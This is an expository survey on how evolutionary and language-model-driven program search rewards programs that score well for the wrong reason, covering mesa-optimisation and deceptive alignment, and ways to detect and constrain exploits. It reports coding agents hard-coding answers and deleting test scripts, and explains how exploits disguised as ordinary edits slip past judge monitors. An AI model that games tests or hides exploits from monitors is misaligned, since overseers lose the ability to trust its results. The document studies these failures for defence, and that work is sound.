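These explanations predict different behaviour when conditions change. A program with a narrow rule usually just starts making mistakes, while one with an aim of its own may work skilfully towards something nobody wanted.

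### Optimisers that produce optimisers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) describe such an aim more exactly in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it contains an explicit objective function and searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on it. The definition depends on how the system works inside, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching.

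A search for programs may produce a program that is itself an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues call the outer search the base optimiser and the program it finds a mesa-optimiser. In evolutionary search, the base optimiser is the loop of variation and selection, and its objective is the fitness function. The mesa-objective is the criterion that the program itself optimises for. Nobody writes this criterion; the search keeps whichever one led to high-scoring behaviour.

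If an evolved program can pursue an aim of its own, its designer faces two separate problems. The first, outer alignment, is making the fitness function match what the designer wants. Goal misspecification is a failure to do this. The second, inner alignment, is making the program's own aim, called its mesa-objective, match the fitness function. Even a perfect fitness function could produce a program with the wrong aim.

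If the program is perfectly good at pursuing its own criterion, two lines describe the situation:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ is the program's contents, π_θ is its behaviour and E is an average over the test cases. The fitness function, O_base, appears only in the first line, where it scores behaviour. Selection therefore can't favour either of two criteria that lead to the same behaviour. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A program that maximises button presses and one that maximises lamplight behave identically, so they get the same score.

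The two programs would behave differently if someone unplugged the lamp. Similarly, an agent that learns to find the door in a maze where all the doors are red may go to the wrong objects in a new maze. If the new maze has blue doors and other red objects, the agent may navigate skilfully to the red objects. This is called goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carry over to the new maze but its goal does not. *Reward Function Design* connects this to AI systems that judge plans with a learned estimate of reward instead of the reward itself. Training brings the estimate close to the reward in the situations it covers, but the two can diverge elsewhere.

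### When selection favours an inner search

Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to show when a base optimiser will tend to produce mesa-optimisers. The program faces N kinds of situation, each of which needs completely different behaviour. The base optimiser has P bits of optimisation to spend, where one bit halves the number of remaining options. It can spend them on tuning the program's behaviour, which it has to divide among the N situations. Or it can spend f(x) bits on giving the program the ability to do x bits of searching whenever it runs. The total for each situation is then

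(P − f(x))/N + x

To take the simplest case, let P be 100 and let each bit of inner search cost 10 bits, so that f(x) = 10x.

| Kinds of situation | Bits per situation from tuning alone | Bits per situation from inner search alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 |

Inner search becomes better than tuning when a program must handle more than ten situations. Tic-tac-toe needs no inner search because a few fixed rules play it perfectly. Chess has far too many positions for a few fixed rules to do the same, and the best chess programs of 2019 used a tree search that programmers had written into them.

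A preference for short programs can have the same effect even when there is only one situation. A list of every turn in a long maze is longer than a general method for finding paths, so a search that rewards brevity might keep the general method. Limits on running time favour the list, because finding a path takes time. FunSearch both favoured shorter programs and discarded slow ones.

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model rests on questionable assumptions. It also leaves out the possibility that an incomplete search procedure is useless. If a program has to evolve in small steps that each score about as well as the last, evolution may never reach a working search procedure. This is probably less of an obstacle in LLM-driven search, because a language model can write a complete tree search in a single reply.

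The argument is theoretical. In 2019 its proponents expected mesa-optimisation mainly in systems more advanced than those that existed then, and noted that it would be hard to tell whether a given neural network contained an optimiser.

### The networks that alternated

A narrow rule can closely resemble a learned aim. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved networks that seemed to have learned which items were poisonous but only alternated their answers. Each network saw one item at a time and either ate it or ignored it. Eating food produced a reward signal, and eating poison a punishment signal. The experimenters randomly changed which items were edible in each generation to prevent evolution from building the answers into the networks.

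Because food and poison always alternated, a network could always choose correctly by eating unless the last item had brought a reward. The network eats the first item and gets a reward, skips the poison, gets no reward, and eats again. Lehman and colleagues describe the evolved solutions as perfect.

Changing which items are poisonous does not expose this rule, because the rule never uses an item's identity. Changing the order does. In the published experiment, which Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, describe, the network sees two foods (F) and two poisons (P) in random order each day. If each day starts with no recent reward, the rule gives these results:

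| Order | Right choices out of 4 |
|---|---|
| F P F P | 4 |
| F P P F | 3 |
| P F P F | 3 |
| F F P P | 1 |
| P F F P | 1 |
| P P F F | 1 |

The average is 54%, hardly better than the 50% a network would get by eating everything. After the experimenters randomised the order, the same general method produced networks that learned. The published networks had a median score of 0.94 out of 1 when evolved with an added penalty on connections, and 0.78 without it.

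The fitness function for the alternating networks, food eaten minus poison eaten, was sound, but the sequences used to calculate it were flawed. The networks are good evidence of a narrow rule, but nothing suggests that they had an aim. The rule turns one signal into one response and doesn't compare outcomes. When the order changes, a network that follows the rule keeps applying it and eats poison, rather than trying another way to get food.

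Ofria's organisms stopped replicating during a test, but a fixed response to the test's inputs is enough to explain this. They need not have had an aim of their own, although their behaviour resembles what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimiser understands the base objective and pursues it only as a means to its own ends.

### Evolved programs that learn or plan

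Most of the evolved programs described so far contain no inner search. Feldt's braking controllers calculated a pressure from a few readings, and a typical GenProg patch deleted a statement. FunSearch is a partial exception because its evolved `priority` function supplies the criterion for choosing points, but a person wrote the `solve` function that picks the highest-ranked ones.

Some AlphaEvolve programs fit the definition of an optimiser better than others. In AlphaEvolve's search mode, a program can improve a mathematical object by trying changes and keeping those that score higher. But it usually selects changes using the problem's own score, which is written in code that a mathematician can read.

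The successful networks of Ellefsen and colleagues are a borderline case. During a network's lifetime, the strength of a connection between two neurons changes by

Δw = η · m · aᵢ · aⱼ

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the activities of the two neurons, η is a fixed learning rate of 0.04, and m is a signal from special neurons that can turn learning up, down or off. The experimenters wrote this formula and defined the rewards. Evolution determined how the reward and punishment signals affected m. The network improves its behaviour by trial and error, but it contains no explicit objective function, so it's unclear whether it counts as an optimiser.

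Other researchers let the aim itself evolve. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a 1991 algorithm in which evolution sets the starting weights of two networks, one that chooses actions and one that evaluates them. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), Kanagawa and Doya simulated agents that needed energy to live longer and have more children. Each agent inherited its parent's reward function, with mutations, and spent its life learning to obtain those rewards. The agents evolved positive rewards for food through birth and death alone.

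An evolved reward doesn't have to match the fitness function. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) describes a search for reward functions for agents that look for food in a grid world where some food is hidden in boxes. The best reward functions also rewarded opening boxes. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) reports a similar result from Satinder Singh and colleagues, who in 2009 exhaustively searched the possible reward functions instead of evolving them. They found that a reward could help the agent even when it differed from what the fitness function would suggest.

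An invented example shows how this could go wrong. An agent gets 1 point for opening a box and 5 for eating, and during evolution every box contains food. The agent then enters a world with ten empty boxes nearby and one piece of food ten steps in the other direction. If each box takes one step to reach and open, ten steps spent on boxes earn 10 points, while ten steps towards the food earn 5. An agent that has learned to maximise its reward will open the boxes and go hungry. Unlike the alternating networks, which made mistakes, this agent competently pursues the wrong aim.

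Evolution may not favour a single fixed aim. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* defines a reward function as aligned with evolution if maximising the reward also maximises fitness. When agents evolve together, each one's fitness depends on how the others behave, so the best reward function keeps changing.

These experiments show that selection can give a program an aim that differs from the fitness function. But programmers built in the learning algorithm that pursues this aim, so the results are much weaker evidence that evolution would invent an inner search on its own. An evolved aim can also be fairly easy to inspect. The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes work in which researchers evolved reward functions for Atari games and simulated robots as formulas so that people could interpret them.

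### Agents built around a frozen language model

In agents such as those of the Darwin Gödel Machine, evolution changes the code around a language model whose weights stay fixed. If the model has any aims, they come from its training, which had a base optimiser and objective different from those of the evolutionary search. Evolution cannot change these aims, but it can keep code that brings out some of the model's tendencies and suppresses others.

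With the workflow that AFlow evolved, the model rarely refused harmful coding requests. It already tended to comply, since it had refused only about a third of these requests under the original workflow.

The code can also add a search of its own, for example by having the model answer several times and then choose the best answer by some criterion. The code supplies the repetition and perhaps the wording of the criterion, while the model supplies the answers and the judgement. The whole agent is arguably an optimiser, though neither part clearly is by itself.

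Changing the code and the model separately can help researchers find the source of an unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour persists when the evolved code runs with a different model, the code is probably responsible. If it persists when the same model runs with the original code, the model is probably responsible. The behaviour may also appear only when that particular code and model run together. The Darwin Gödel Machine's coding scores suggest that such interactions matter, because the same evolved code helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet much more than o3-mini. Those scores measure skill, but researchers could make the same comparison for behaviour that looks goal-directed.

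### The comparison with human evolution

The best-known argument that selection can produce a program with its own aims comes from biology. Natural selection favours organisms that pass on their genes. According to *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), nature defines no reward function for organisms, so evolution must have led to some kind of intrinsic preferences. Humans plan and search for ways to get what they want, but few want to spread their genes for its own sake, and some decide not to have children. On this view, evolution is a base optimiser and human brains are mesa-optimisers with a different objective.

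Hubinger and colleagues offer a reason why humans evolved aims other than spreading their genes. Food, company and the avoidance of pain were good guides to reproductive success for early humans, and easy to perceive. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Early humans also couldn't observe DNA, so they would have needed an inborn model of it. Simple aims that usually lead to reproduction take less information to encode and less computation to pursue.

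Some writers present evolution only as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and they don't expect the analogy to hold up under close scrutiny. Some people have also used it to predict a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas while the methods that kept it aligned stop working.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human case depended on circumstances that ordinary AI training lacks. Evolution takes one step per generation, while a brain that makes two updates per second makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years. In most species, nearly all this learning is lost when the animal dies. Human culture began to preserve some of it, and by Pope's estimate, preserving only one part in 10,000 would make culture advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. AI developers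 already put most of their computing power into one large training run, so they have no comparable amount of lost learning to recover.

Pope also objects to a common use of evolution as evidence about aims, which compares humans in the ancestral environment to an AI system in training and modern humans to the same system after release. Each human learns from birth, so he considers ancient and modern humans products of different training runs. On this view, their different behaviour is weak evidence of how one trained system would behave in new conditions.

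*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* replies that part of Pope's essay is misleading about evolutionary history. It treats as central his claim that what each generation learns is lost. That claim is too broad, since many young songbirds learn their songs from adults.

Pope's conclusion that evolution provides no evidence also seems too strong. If humans cared directly about their genes, that would be some reason to think selection instils the aim it selects for. So the fact that they don't must be at least weak evidence against this. And if aims depend on what each new learner experiences, an AI developer still has to worry about what its system will learn from those experiences.

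### When the search really is evolutionary

Pope's argument is about ordinary AI training, in which a single process adjusts the model's weights directly. He describes the gap between human values and reproductive fitness as "an easily predicted consequence" of evolution's two-level structure, in which a slow outer process shapes learners that start afresh each generation. Some evolutionary searches have the same structure, so his explanation supports the analogy with human evolution in those cases.

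In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, an outer process changes reward functions and an inner process learns to obtain the rewards. The networks of Ellefsen and colleagues also have two levels, and the experimenters reset the learned connections to random values before each lifetime. But a network gets only 120 choices in a lifetime of three years, with two seasons a year, five days a season and four items a day. That is about ten million times fewer than the number of brain updates in Pope's estimate.

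Pope lists three conditions for repeating what happened in human evolution: an inner optimiser whose objective leaves out human values, billions of times more optimisation by the inner process than by the outer one, and no supervision of the inner process. The imbalance in optimisation matters for a sudden jump in abilities, but aims can diverge with a much smaller one. For example, an agent rewarded for opening boxes can have the wrong aim after very little learning.

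His point about different training runs also depends on the kind of program. An evolved sorting program that doesn't learn while it runs is the same before and after release, so if it fails on new inputs, it has failed to generalise. An agent that inherits a reward function and learns afresh in a new environment does go through a new training run. But it keeps the inherited reward for opening boxes, so it can still learn to pursue the wrong thing.

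The comparison with humans is of little use for simple formulas and patches, because they have nothing like a brain that could hold an aim. Self-modifying agents differ from animals in that their descendants inherit edited code directly. Improvements already accumulate from one generation to the next, so the arrival of something like culture should not cause a sudden change. Pope accepts that AI systems that contribute to AI research could still cause rapid progress, through a feedback loop that human evolution lacked. If an agent writes a flawed criterion into its own prompt, its descendants can inherit that too, without having to learn it again.

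## Detecting programs that score well for the wrong reason

To tell whether a program scored well for the wrong reason, a designer needs evidence besides the score, such as the program's results on new inputs, a separate measurement, the files it changed, its code or its ancestry. Each kind of evidence exposes some bad programs and misses others.

### Held-out tests

The simplest method is to run the winner on held-out tests, which requires extra cases with known right answers.

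*EvoRank* (Patel and Patel, 2026) used a language model to evolve programs that rank hotels for an online travel site. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the hotels that people clicked or booked are near the top of the list. In the first experiment, the search could change only the formula that guided the ranking model's training. Scores rose steadily during the search, but on about 60,000 held-out queries the best evolved formula beat the original by only 0.0002, a difference well within chance. The search's own scoring had a margin of error of 0.007 to 0.009, while most of the changes it compared affected the score by less than 0.005, so it was mainly selecting programs that had scored well by chance. Increasing the number of scoring queries from 1,600 to 6,000 halved the noise and tripled the gain that remained on held-out queries.

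In the second experiment, the search could change the whole ranking program. The best program gained 0.018 on the queries used for selection and 0.013 on the held-out ones, so about 70% of the apparent improvement was real. As a low-effort test before such a search, Patel and Patel suggest building one improved program by hand and going ahead only if its gain is at least 2.5 times the noise.

Held-out tests can miss programs that fail rarely. A program that gives wrong answers on one input in ten still passes ten random held-out tests 35% of the time. Held-out tests also miss any fault they share with the tests used during the search. The networks that alternated between eating and skipping would have passed any number of held-out tests in which food and poison also alternated. If the measuring code records a crash as a pass, it will do so on held-out tests too.

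### Re-running the winner under a different check

Rerunning the winning program with the same evaluator exposes only noise, such as a lucky timing. To expose an exploit, the second run has to measure something the first did not. The audit by Oved and colleagues did this by counting the transactions in each schedule.

*Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), another paper by the same team, traces that exploit to the benchmark's validity function, which doesn't check whether a schedule includes every transaction. It notes that one or three runs would rarely have exposed the flaw, while forty did. If 2.5% of runs end in a program that exploits the flaw, three runs have only about a 7% chance of producing one. More runs make it more likely that such a program wins, but they also give the designer a better chance of noticing that the evaluator is broken.

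The method depends on the designer knowing what to measure, and this was harder to know for Cloudcast's false prices than for missing transactions. When the designer does know, the check can take very little extra work. Oved and colleagues point out that storing one coverage number for each candidate during the search would have made all their re-runs unnecessary.

### Comparing a patch with the program it replaces

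In program repair, the designer can use the faulty program as a reference, because it already does most things correctly. A tool can generate new inputs, run the program on them before and after the patch, and look for suspicious differences. But nobody has written down the right output for these inputs.

*Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair* (Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues, 2017) presents Opad, a tool for C programs that avoids this problem by looking only for behaviour that is always wrong. Opad randomly changes existing test inputs to create new tests, which numbered between 452 and 31,904 per bug, and checks for crashes and memory errors. It rejects a patch if the patched program fails any test that the original program passed. Opad compares the two programs because large programs have other bugs, and a correct patch shouldn't be rejected for leaving those in place.

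The patch filter Opad removed 321 of 427 overfitted patches (75.2%) that GenProg, AE, Kali and SPR had produced for 45 bugs. This led to a correct patch for only one more bug. Rejecting a wrong patch lets the search continue, but the search then yields a correct patch only if the system can generate one and the filter rejects every wrong patch generated before it.

The result did not carry over to Java, which prevents most memory errors. In *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2018) applied an adapted version of Opad's method to 110 incorrect Java patches. It caught none with up to 20 generated tests per patch, and three with up to 50.

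Their own filter compares the sequence of statements that a program executes before and after the patch. A correct patch should barely change what happens on tests that already passed, and should clearly change what happens on tests that failed. The difference between two runs a and b is

distance(a, b) = 1 − |LCS(a, b)| / max(|a|, |b|)

where LCS is the longest sequence of statements that appears in both runs in the same order, and the bars denote length. For example, jKali "repaired" a chart-drawing method by making it return immediately. The tests checked only that no error occurred, so they passed. If a passing test used to execute 20 statements and now executes only the first, the distance is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. The filter blocks a patch if the distance on any passing test is at least 0.25, or at least as large as the average distance on the failing tests. It can also use generated inputs,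 by assuming that an input passes or fails like the existing test whose run it most resembles.

The filter blocked 62 of the 110 incorrect patches (56.3%) and none of the 29 correct ones. That raises the share of correct patches from 21% to 38%, so most of the remaining patches are still wrong. Passing all 29 correct patches also doesn't prove that the filter is harmless. When Xiong and colleagues applied it to 194 patches written by developers, it blocked 16 (8%), all of which had substantially changed the order of execution. A filter that wrongly blocks 8% of correct patches would still pass 29 out of 29 about 8% of the time.

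The behaviour filter missed 48 incorrect patches, mostly because it had too little evidence. In 21 cases, typically only one failing test and no passing test reached the patched method. In 27 cases, some of them among those 21, the test generator produced no input that revealed the error. A second filter, a list of typical bad edits, caught 27 incorrect patches, including 14 that the behaviour filter had missed. Together, the two filters would have caught 76 of the 110 incorrect patches and wrongly rejected one correct patch.

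*Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) found that adding generated tests to the repair process had little effect on discarding overfitting patches, and warns against naively feeding generated tests to a repair system.

Detection is easier when someone has already written a correct patch. The tests that Ye and colleagues generated from developers' fixes caught most overfitting patches and wrongly rejected only 6 of 257 correct ones (2.3%). *Invalidator* (Le-Cong, Luong and colleagues, 2023) instead infers rules that hold whenever a program runs. For example, one of Kali's patches stopped an endless loop by leaving it after the first pass, so a counter that should have risen by varying amounts always rose by exactly one. Together with a model trained on labelled patches, this method caught 79% of 508 overfitting patches, and 97% of the patches it flagged were overfitting. Both methods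 are useful for measuring how good a repair system is, but they can't guide a real repair because they need the correct patch that the repair is meant to find.

### Hidden tests, file changes and judge models compared

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared three ways to detect cheating in code written by three language-model agents, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. Each agent received 154 hard programming problems in a folder that also contained the tests and the script that ran them, which made cheating easy. The three detectors were a set of up to ten hidden tests per problem, a record of any changes to the test files, and other language models that judged the submitted code. The agents worked on each problem separately, without evolutionary search.

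The comparison is clearest on the 145 problems whose tests were fair. These are the programs from all three agents that passed the visible tests, in numbers calculated from the published percentages:

| Type of program | Passed the hidden tests | Failed a hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 258 | 4 |
| Shortcut that works only for some inputs | 3 | 3 |
| Hard-coded answers | 0 | 2 |
| Correct program, but the agent changed or deleted the test script | 6 | 0 |

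The hidden tests caught both programs with hard-coded answers but missed half of the shortcuts. Four of the programs they flagged, almost half, were false positives. Three of these were too slow, and the fourth did not handle an unusual case.

Monitoring the test files caught only Gemini, which had edited the test script once and otherwise deleted it after its program had passed. Its programs were correct in every case, so the monitoring exposed tampering but no faulty programs. It could not detect hard-coded answers or shortcuts, because neither requires changing the test files. File monitoring would be more useful against programs like the GenProg candidate that deleted the answer files.

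The judge models did best. On the fair problems, GPT-5 missed no known case of cheating by Codex or Claude Code and raised one false alarm. On nine problems with faulty or overly strict tests, it missed two cases and raised two false alarms, though Gabor and colleagues considered nearly all of these debatable. The agents also cheated far more on those nine problems, and Codex hard-coded answers to four of them.

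These numbers are too small to show that judges are reliable. The comparison includes only 12 confirmed cases of cheating, and two misses in 12 are compatible with a true miss rate from about 2% to 48%. People also mainly reviewed programs that at least one detector had flagged, so an exploit that every detector missed would usually have counted as honest. Gabor and colleagues add that short contest problems are probably easier to judge than large codebases, and cite another study in which judges did substantially worse on SWE-bench.

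### How Vesper keeps flagged programs from reproducing

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, an evolutionary search system that uses a second agent to review programs. A coding agent edits a parent program, an evaluator scores the result, and the second agent reads the code to decide whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper excludes any program flagged as an exploit from the pool of possible parents, whatever its score.

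They tested Vesper by packing 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of the radii is as large as possible. Each setting had two runs of 40 million tokens. These are the results with the stronger of two models, GPT-5.2-Codex, when agents could not consult the records of earlier attempts:

| | With the judge | Without the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per run | 338 | 452 |
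| Share flagged as exploits | 7.8% | – |
| Best score the system reported | 2.63599 | More than 10 billion |
| Best score after removing those above 3 | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |

The judge kept impossible scores out of the results. Without those scores, the table shows a tie between runs with and without the judge, although Ishibashi and colleagues say the judge also improved the search. In another setting, where agents could consult the records, the runs with the judge did slightly worse. The judge also took tokens that could have been used to generate more candidates. With a cheaper model that produced no detected exploits, adding the judge lowered the best score. Two runs per setting are too few to measure small effects, and the experiment did not measure how many exploits the judge missed or how many legitimate programs it rejected.

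For this task, a geometric bound gives a check that takes less computation. The circles can't cover more than the whole square, and for a given total area the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal. So the sum can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88, and any higher score must be false. This check never rejects a valid packing, but it would accept an invalid one with a score of 2.7.

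### What a judge's misses do to the winner

Suppose a search produces 8,000 candidates, and 8 of them are exploits that outscore every honest program. A judge reads every candidate and misses 5% of exploits. If the misses are independent, the judge has a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of catching all 8, which leaves a 34% chance that at least one passes. The search may then select that exploit, because it outscores every honest program.

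The judge still helps a great deal. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, a program that reaches the top through an exploit is worth 0, while the best program without an exploit among 8,000 is worth about 2.7. With this judge, the expected value of the winner is 66% of 2.7, or about 1.8.

But misses are usually not independent, because exploits that share ancestry also share code. If all eight are copies of one program and the judge always gives the same code the same verdict, it catches either all of them or none:

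| The eight exploits | Chance that at least one passes | Average number that pass when any does |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 34% | 1.2 |
| Copies of one program | 5% | 8 |

Shared ancestry makes a complete failure less likely here, but it also means checking more members of the same family adds no protection. Running the same judge again doesn't help either if that judge misses the exploit because of how the code is written.

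Reproduction then increases the number of misses, even if the judge is as good as before, because the population comes to contain more of the exploits that the judge fails to recognise. Suppose that seven of the eight exploits are obvious and each has a 1% chance of getting past the judge, while the eighth looks like ordinary tidying and has a 33% chance. The average miss rate is still 5%, but the disguised exploit accounts for more than 80% of the expected misses. If it passes and has 20 children that inherit the disguise, an average of 6.6 of them will pass too, compared with one at a 5% miss rate.

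A detector used during the search becomes part of the fitness function. A program that the detector flags has no offspring, so fitness (w in the Price equation) depends on the detector's verdict as well as the score. Programs that score well and pass the detector have the most offspring, whether they do the intended task or exploit the score in a way that is hard to recognise. Ofria's organisms evolved to pass a test in this way without a language model being involved.

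A designer can reduce the problem by using one detector during the search and a different one at the end. The final check has to stay out of selection, but a designer can easily bring it back in by accident, for example by restarting the search whenever a program fails the check. Suppose that every search ends in an exploit and the final check misses 5% of them. If the misses are independent, an exploit is more likely than not to have passed after 14 attempts.

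### Removing inactive code before reading

Evolved programs are often too cluttered for a person to judge. A simplifier can delete one piece at a time, keeping each deletion that leaves the program's output or score unchanged. *Instruction-Level Design of Local Optimisers using Push GP* (2019) reports that evolved programs are rarely easy to understand, but that removing instructions with no effect on the output often reduces them to compact expressions. The researchers then watched the shortened programs run to see what strategies they used.

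Simplification can also repair a program by accident. Deleting the last term of the rival x² + x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) leaves its score unchanged, so a simplifier that checks only the score removes that term, leaving the program the designer wanted. Some researchers therefore simplify programs before testing them. In *Comparing and Combining Lexicase Selection and Novelty Search* (2019), every successful program is automatically simplified before it is run on the held-out tests.

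*Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (2018) measured the benefit of simplification on 18 programming problems. Of all the programs that passed the training cases during simplification, 79.9% also worked perfectly on unseen cases. For the final, simplified program of each run, the figure was 84.3%, though on one problem it was only 72%. Among only the runs that reached the smallest program size, it was 100%. This supports doing many runs and taking the shortest solution, at least for small programs like these.

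A simplifier makes an exploit easier to see by removing the surplus code around it. It cannot remove an exploit that the score depends on, because that would lower the score. In the example of the list that reports a false length, it would have to keep the line that returns 1000. However, it may also delete code that matters only in untested situations, such as a security check, so the designer should keep the original program and compare the two.

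### Tracing a sudden jump in score

If the search has stored each program's parents, a designer can also trace a program's ancestry to the first program after a sudden jump in score and compare its code with its parent's. In Poudel and colleagues' search for a cache policy, that comparison would have revealed five missing characters. Comparing the two programs is much quicker than reading a whole program, and finding where the jump occurred also identifies the descendants that need checking.

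Vesper stores the information needed to detect programs that score well for the wrong reason, including ancestry, scores and code changes. Its agents can query these records, for example to study the changes behind rapid gains elsewhere in the search. A designer could use the same query to look for exploits. Letting agents study rapid gains may be risky, because they could mistake a missed exploit for an especially good idea and copy it. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the judge flagged 16.6% of candidates when agents had access to the records and 7.8% when they did not, but each setup was run only twice, so the difference could be due to chance.

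Some exploits cause no visible jump in score. The false prices in Cloudcast raised one strategy's advantage only slightly. Feldt's braking controllers scored almost perfectly from the start, so there were no earlier normal scores to compare them with. A lineage that passes from x·x + x to its rival changes its behaviour with no change in score. In these cases, the designer has to follow some other measurement along the lineage, as Ofria eventually did with replication rates.

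### What Rice's theorem rules out

No detector can be perfect for all programs. Rice's theorem (1953) concerns properties of what a program computes, such as whether it sorts every list correctly. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can always correctly determine whether an arbitrary program in a general-purpose language has it.

No algorithm can decide in general whether a program sorts correctly. Suppose a perfect checker for sorting programs existed. For any program P, write a new program that runs P, ignores its output, and then sorts its own input with a method known to be correct. The new program sorts correctly if and only if P eventually stops. The checker could therefore determine whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do. For the same reason, as Le-Cong and colleagues note, even a developer's correct patch does not give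 a general way to decide whether another patch is equivalent to it.

The theorem rules out any single method that works for every program, but a particular program can still have a proof of correctness, like those for the Kakeya constructions. A checker that accepts only programs it can prove correct can also be useful, even if it rejects some correct ones. The theorem doesn't apply to observations of a single run, such as whether a program deleted a file within ten seconds.

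A finite set of fitness cases can prove a program correct if the programming language is restricted enough. If programs can only add, subtract and multiply x and constants, each one computes a polynomial. Two polynomials of degree 3 or lower that agree at four different points are identical. So if the designer limits the search for x² + x to polynomials of degree 3 or lower and adds x = 3 to the three existing fitness cases, any program with zero error is correct for every x.

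## Constraining what evolution can change and what it is rewarded for

Restricting the programs, for example to polynomials of degree 3 or lower, can replace a lot of testing. Designers can also change the evaluator, how the search chooses parents, or the specification itself, and each change stops different exploits.

### Limiting the edits

One mild restriction is to assign types to the parts of a program. *Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking* (Katz and Peled, 2014) represents programs as trees in which each instruction accepts only certain types of parts, so a `while` loop always has a condition and a body. A grammar does much the same by listing the forms a program may take. Such rules eliminate programs that would not run, but they don't stop most exploits, which are valid code.

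A restricted language can also leave out the instructions an exploit needs. A sorting network is a fixed list of steps, each of which compares two positions and swaps their contents if they are out of order. Because it can only swap, it can't return an empty list or invent numbers. Checking that the output is in order is therefore enough for a sorting network, though it was not enough for GenProg's sorting program. Language models usually write general-purpose code, which offers no such guarantee.

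In general-purpose code, designers can mark the sections that the search may edit and accept only small find-and-replace edits. Cheng and colleagues recommend this because they saw more exploits when the model could rewrite whole files. One of their examples is the PRISM program that deleted the GPU memory limit. They argue that with small edits, the limit could have stayed outside the editable section. They also suggest limiting the number of lines an edit may change, and removing code that the search doesn't need before allowing full rewrites. Their evidence is experience with individual cases, so it doesn't show how much each restriction helps.

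Markers protect code only if the software enforces them. OpenEvolve did not, so Poudel and colleagues call its markers "documentary". Besides the deleted characters that disabled compression, an edit outside the markers cut a data structure from 22 fields to 5. Poudel and colleagues propose adding about ten lines of code to reject such edits and a sentence in the prompt telling the model about the markers. Cheng and colleagues also used OpenEvolve, so small edits would have protected the memory limit only if their version enforced the markers.

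Enforcement would not have stopped all the cache exploits either. In the two earlier runs that ended with a score of 95.6, the search was apparently allowed to edit the code that selected tokens. Counting the tokens in the output catches the exploit in both places.

### Hardening the evaluator

The safest arrangement is to keep the evaluator separate from the candidate. The candidate runs in its own process and writes its answer as plain numbers, and a second process that the candidate can't modify computes the score. The candidate then can't raise its score by returning a list that reports a false length, because the second process counts the numbers itself. If the second process calculates the correct answer only after the candidate has finished, a GPU kernel can't copy that answer from leftover memory.

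The evaluator should also recompute every quantity that affects the score. In Cloudcast, it could look up the price of each route in its own copy of the network instead of accepting the program's figure. It also has to check each property a valid answer must have. Besides counting the tokens a cache policy keeps, Poudel and colleagues now reject repeated positions and positions outside the text.

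Researchers disagree about what to do with programs that fail such checks. Poudel and colleagues classify them as invalid and don't score them. Cheng and colleagues prefer to give them a low score, because such programs may contain good ideas. In one of their tasks, a program that ran past its 600-second limit became the best of the run after a repair cut its running time to 2.6 seconds. If invalid programs are scored, they should score below every valid one. Halving the score of the transaction scheduler that placed 3 of 300 transactions, for example, would have left it with about 10,600, more than twice the score of the best valid schedules.

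Sometimes the candidate and the evaluator are hard to separate because the candidate is itself a training program, with its own data and its own measure of success. Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025), in *Progress over Points*, faced this problem with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. A program must reach a validation loss of 3.28, where a lower loss means better predictions. The language model may edit any part of the program, but when the program runs, the environment overrides certain settings with its own:

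- the data for training and validation
- the length of the validation sequences
- the function that calculates the loss
- the masks that determine which parts of the text the model can use for each prediction

A program that switches to easier validation data, for example, gains nothing because the environment switches the data back. The search used an adapted version of OpenEvolve with OpenAI's o3 and tried about 900 programs. The best took 172.68 seconds, compared with 175.2 for the leading program at the time. Most of the speedup came from storing some large matrices at lower precision.

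These overrides protect the measurements but not the formula that combines them. During the search, Jin and colleagues rank programs by the average time per training step multiplied by the final loss, where lower is better. A program that halves the time per step but raises the loss from 3.28 to 5 improves this score by 24%, although it fails the contest. A separate check on the loss prevents such a program from setting a record, but the program can still rank above valid ones in the database.

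An evaluator can also cause overfitting by testing too few situations or revealing too much about them. One of Cheng and colleagues' tasks was to run jobs on cheap cloud machines that may become unavailable at any time. Programs evolved on a single pattern of availability did worse on new patterns, and adding varied patterns reduced the problem. Evolution cut costs by 7.7% when the feedback in the prompt showed only the total cost, by 13.0% when it showed the five worst cases, and by 10.2% when it broke down every case. Cheng and colleagues attribute the smaller saving with the full breakdown to overfitting.

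### Changing how parents are chosen

A selection method can use only the information it receives. For example, the program x·x + x and its rival both have zero error at 0, 1 and 2, so a method that uses only those errors cannot identify the right one.

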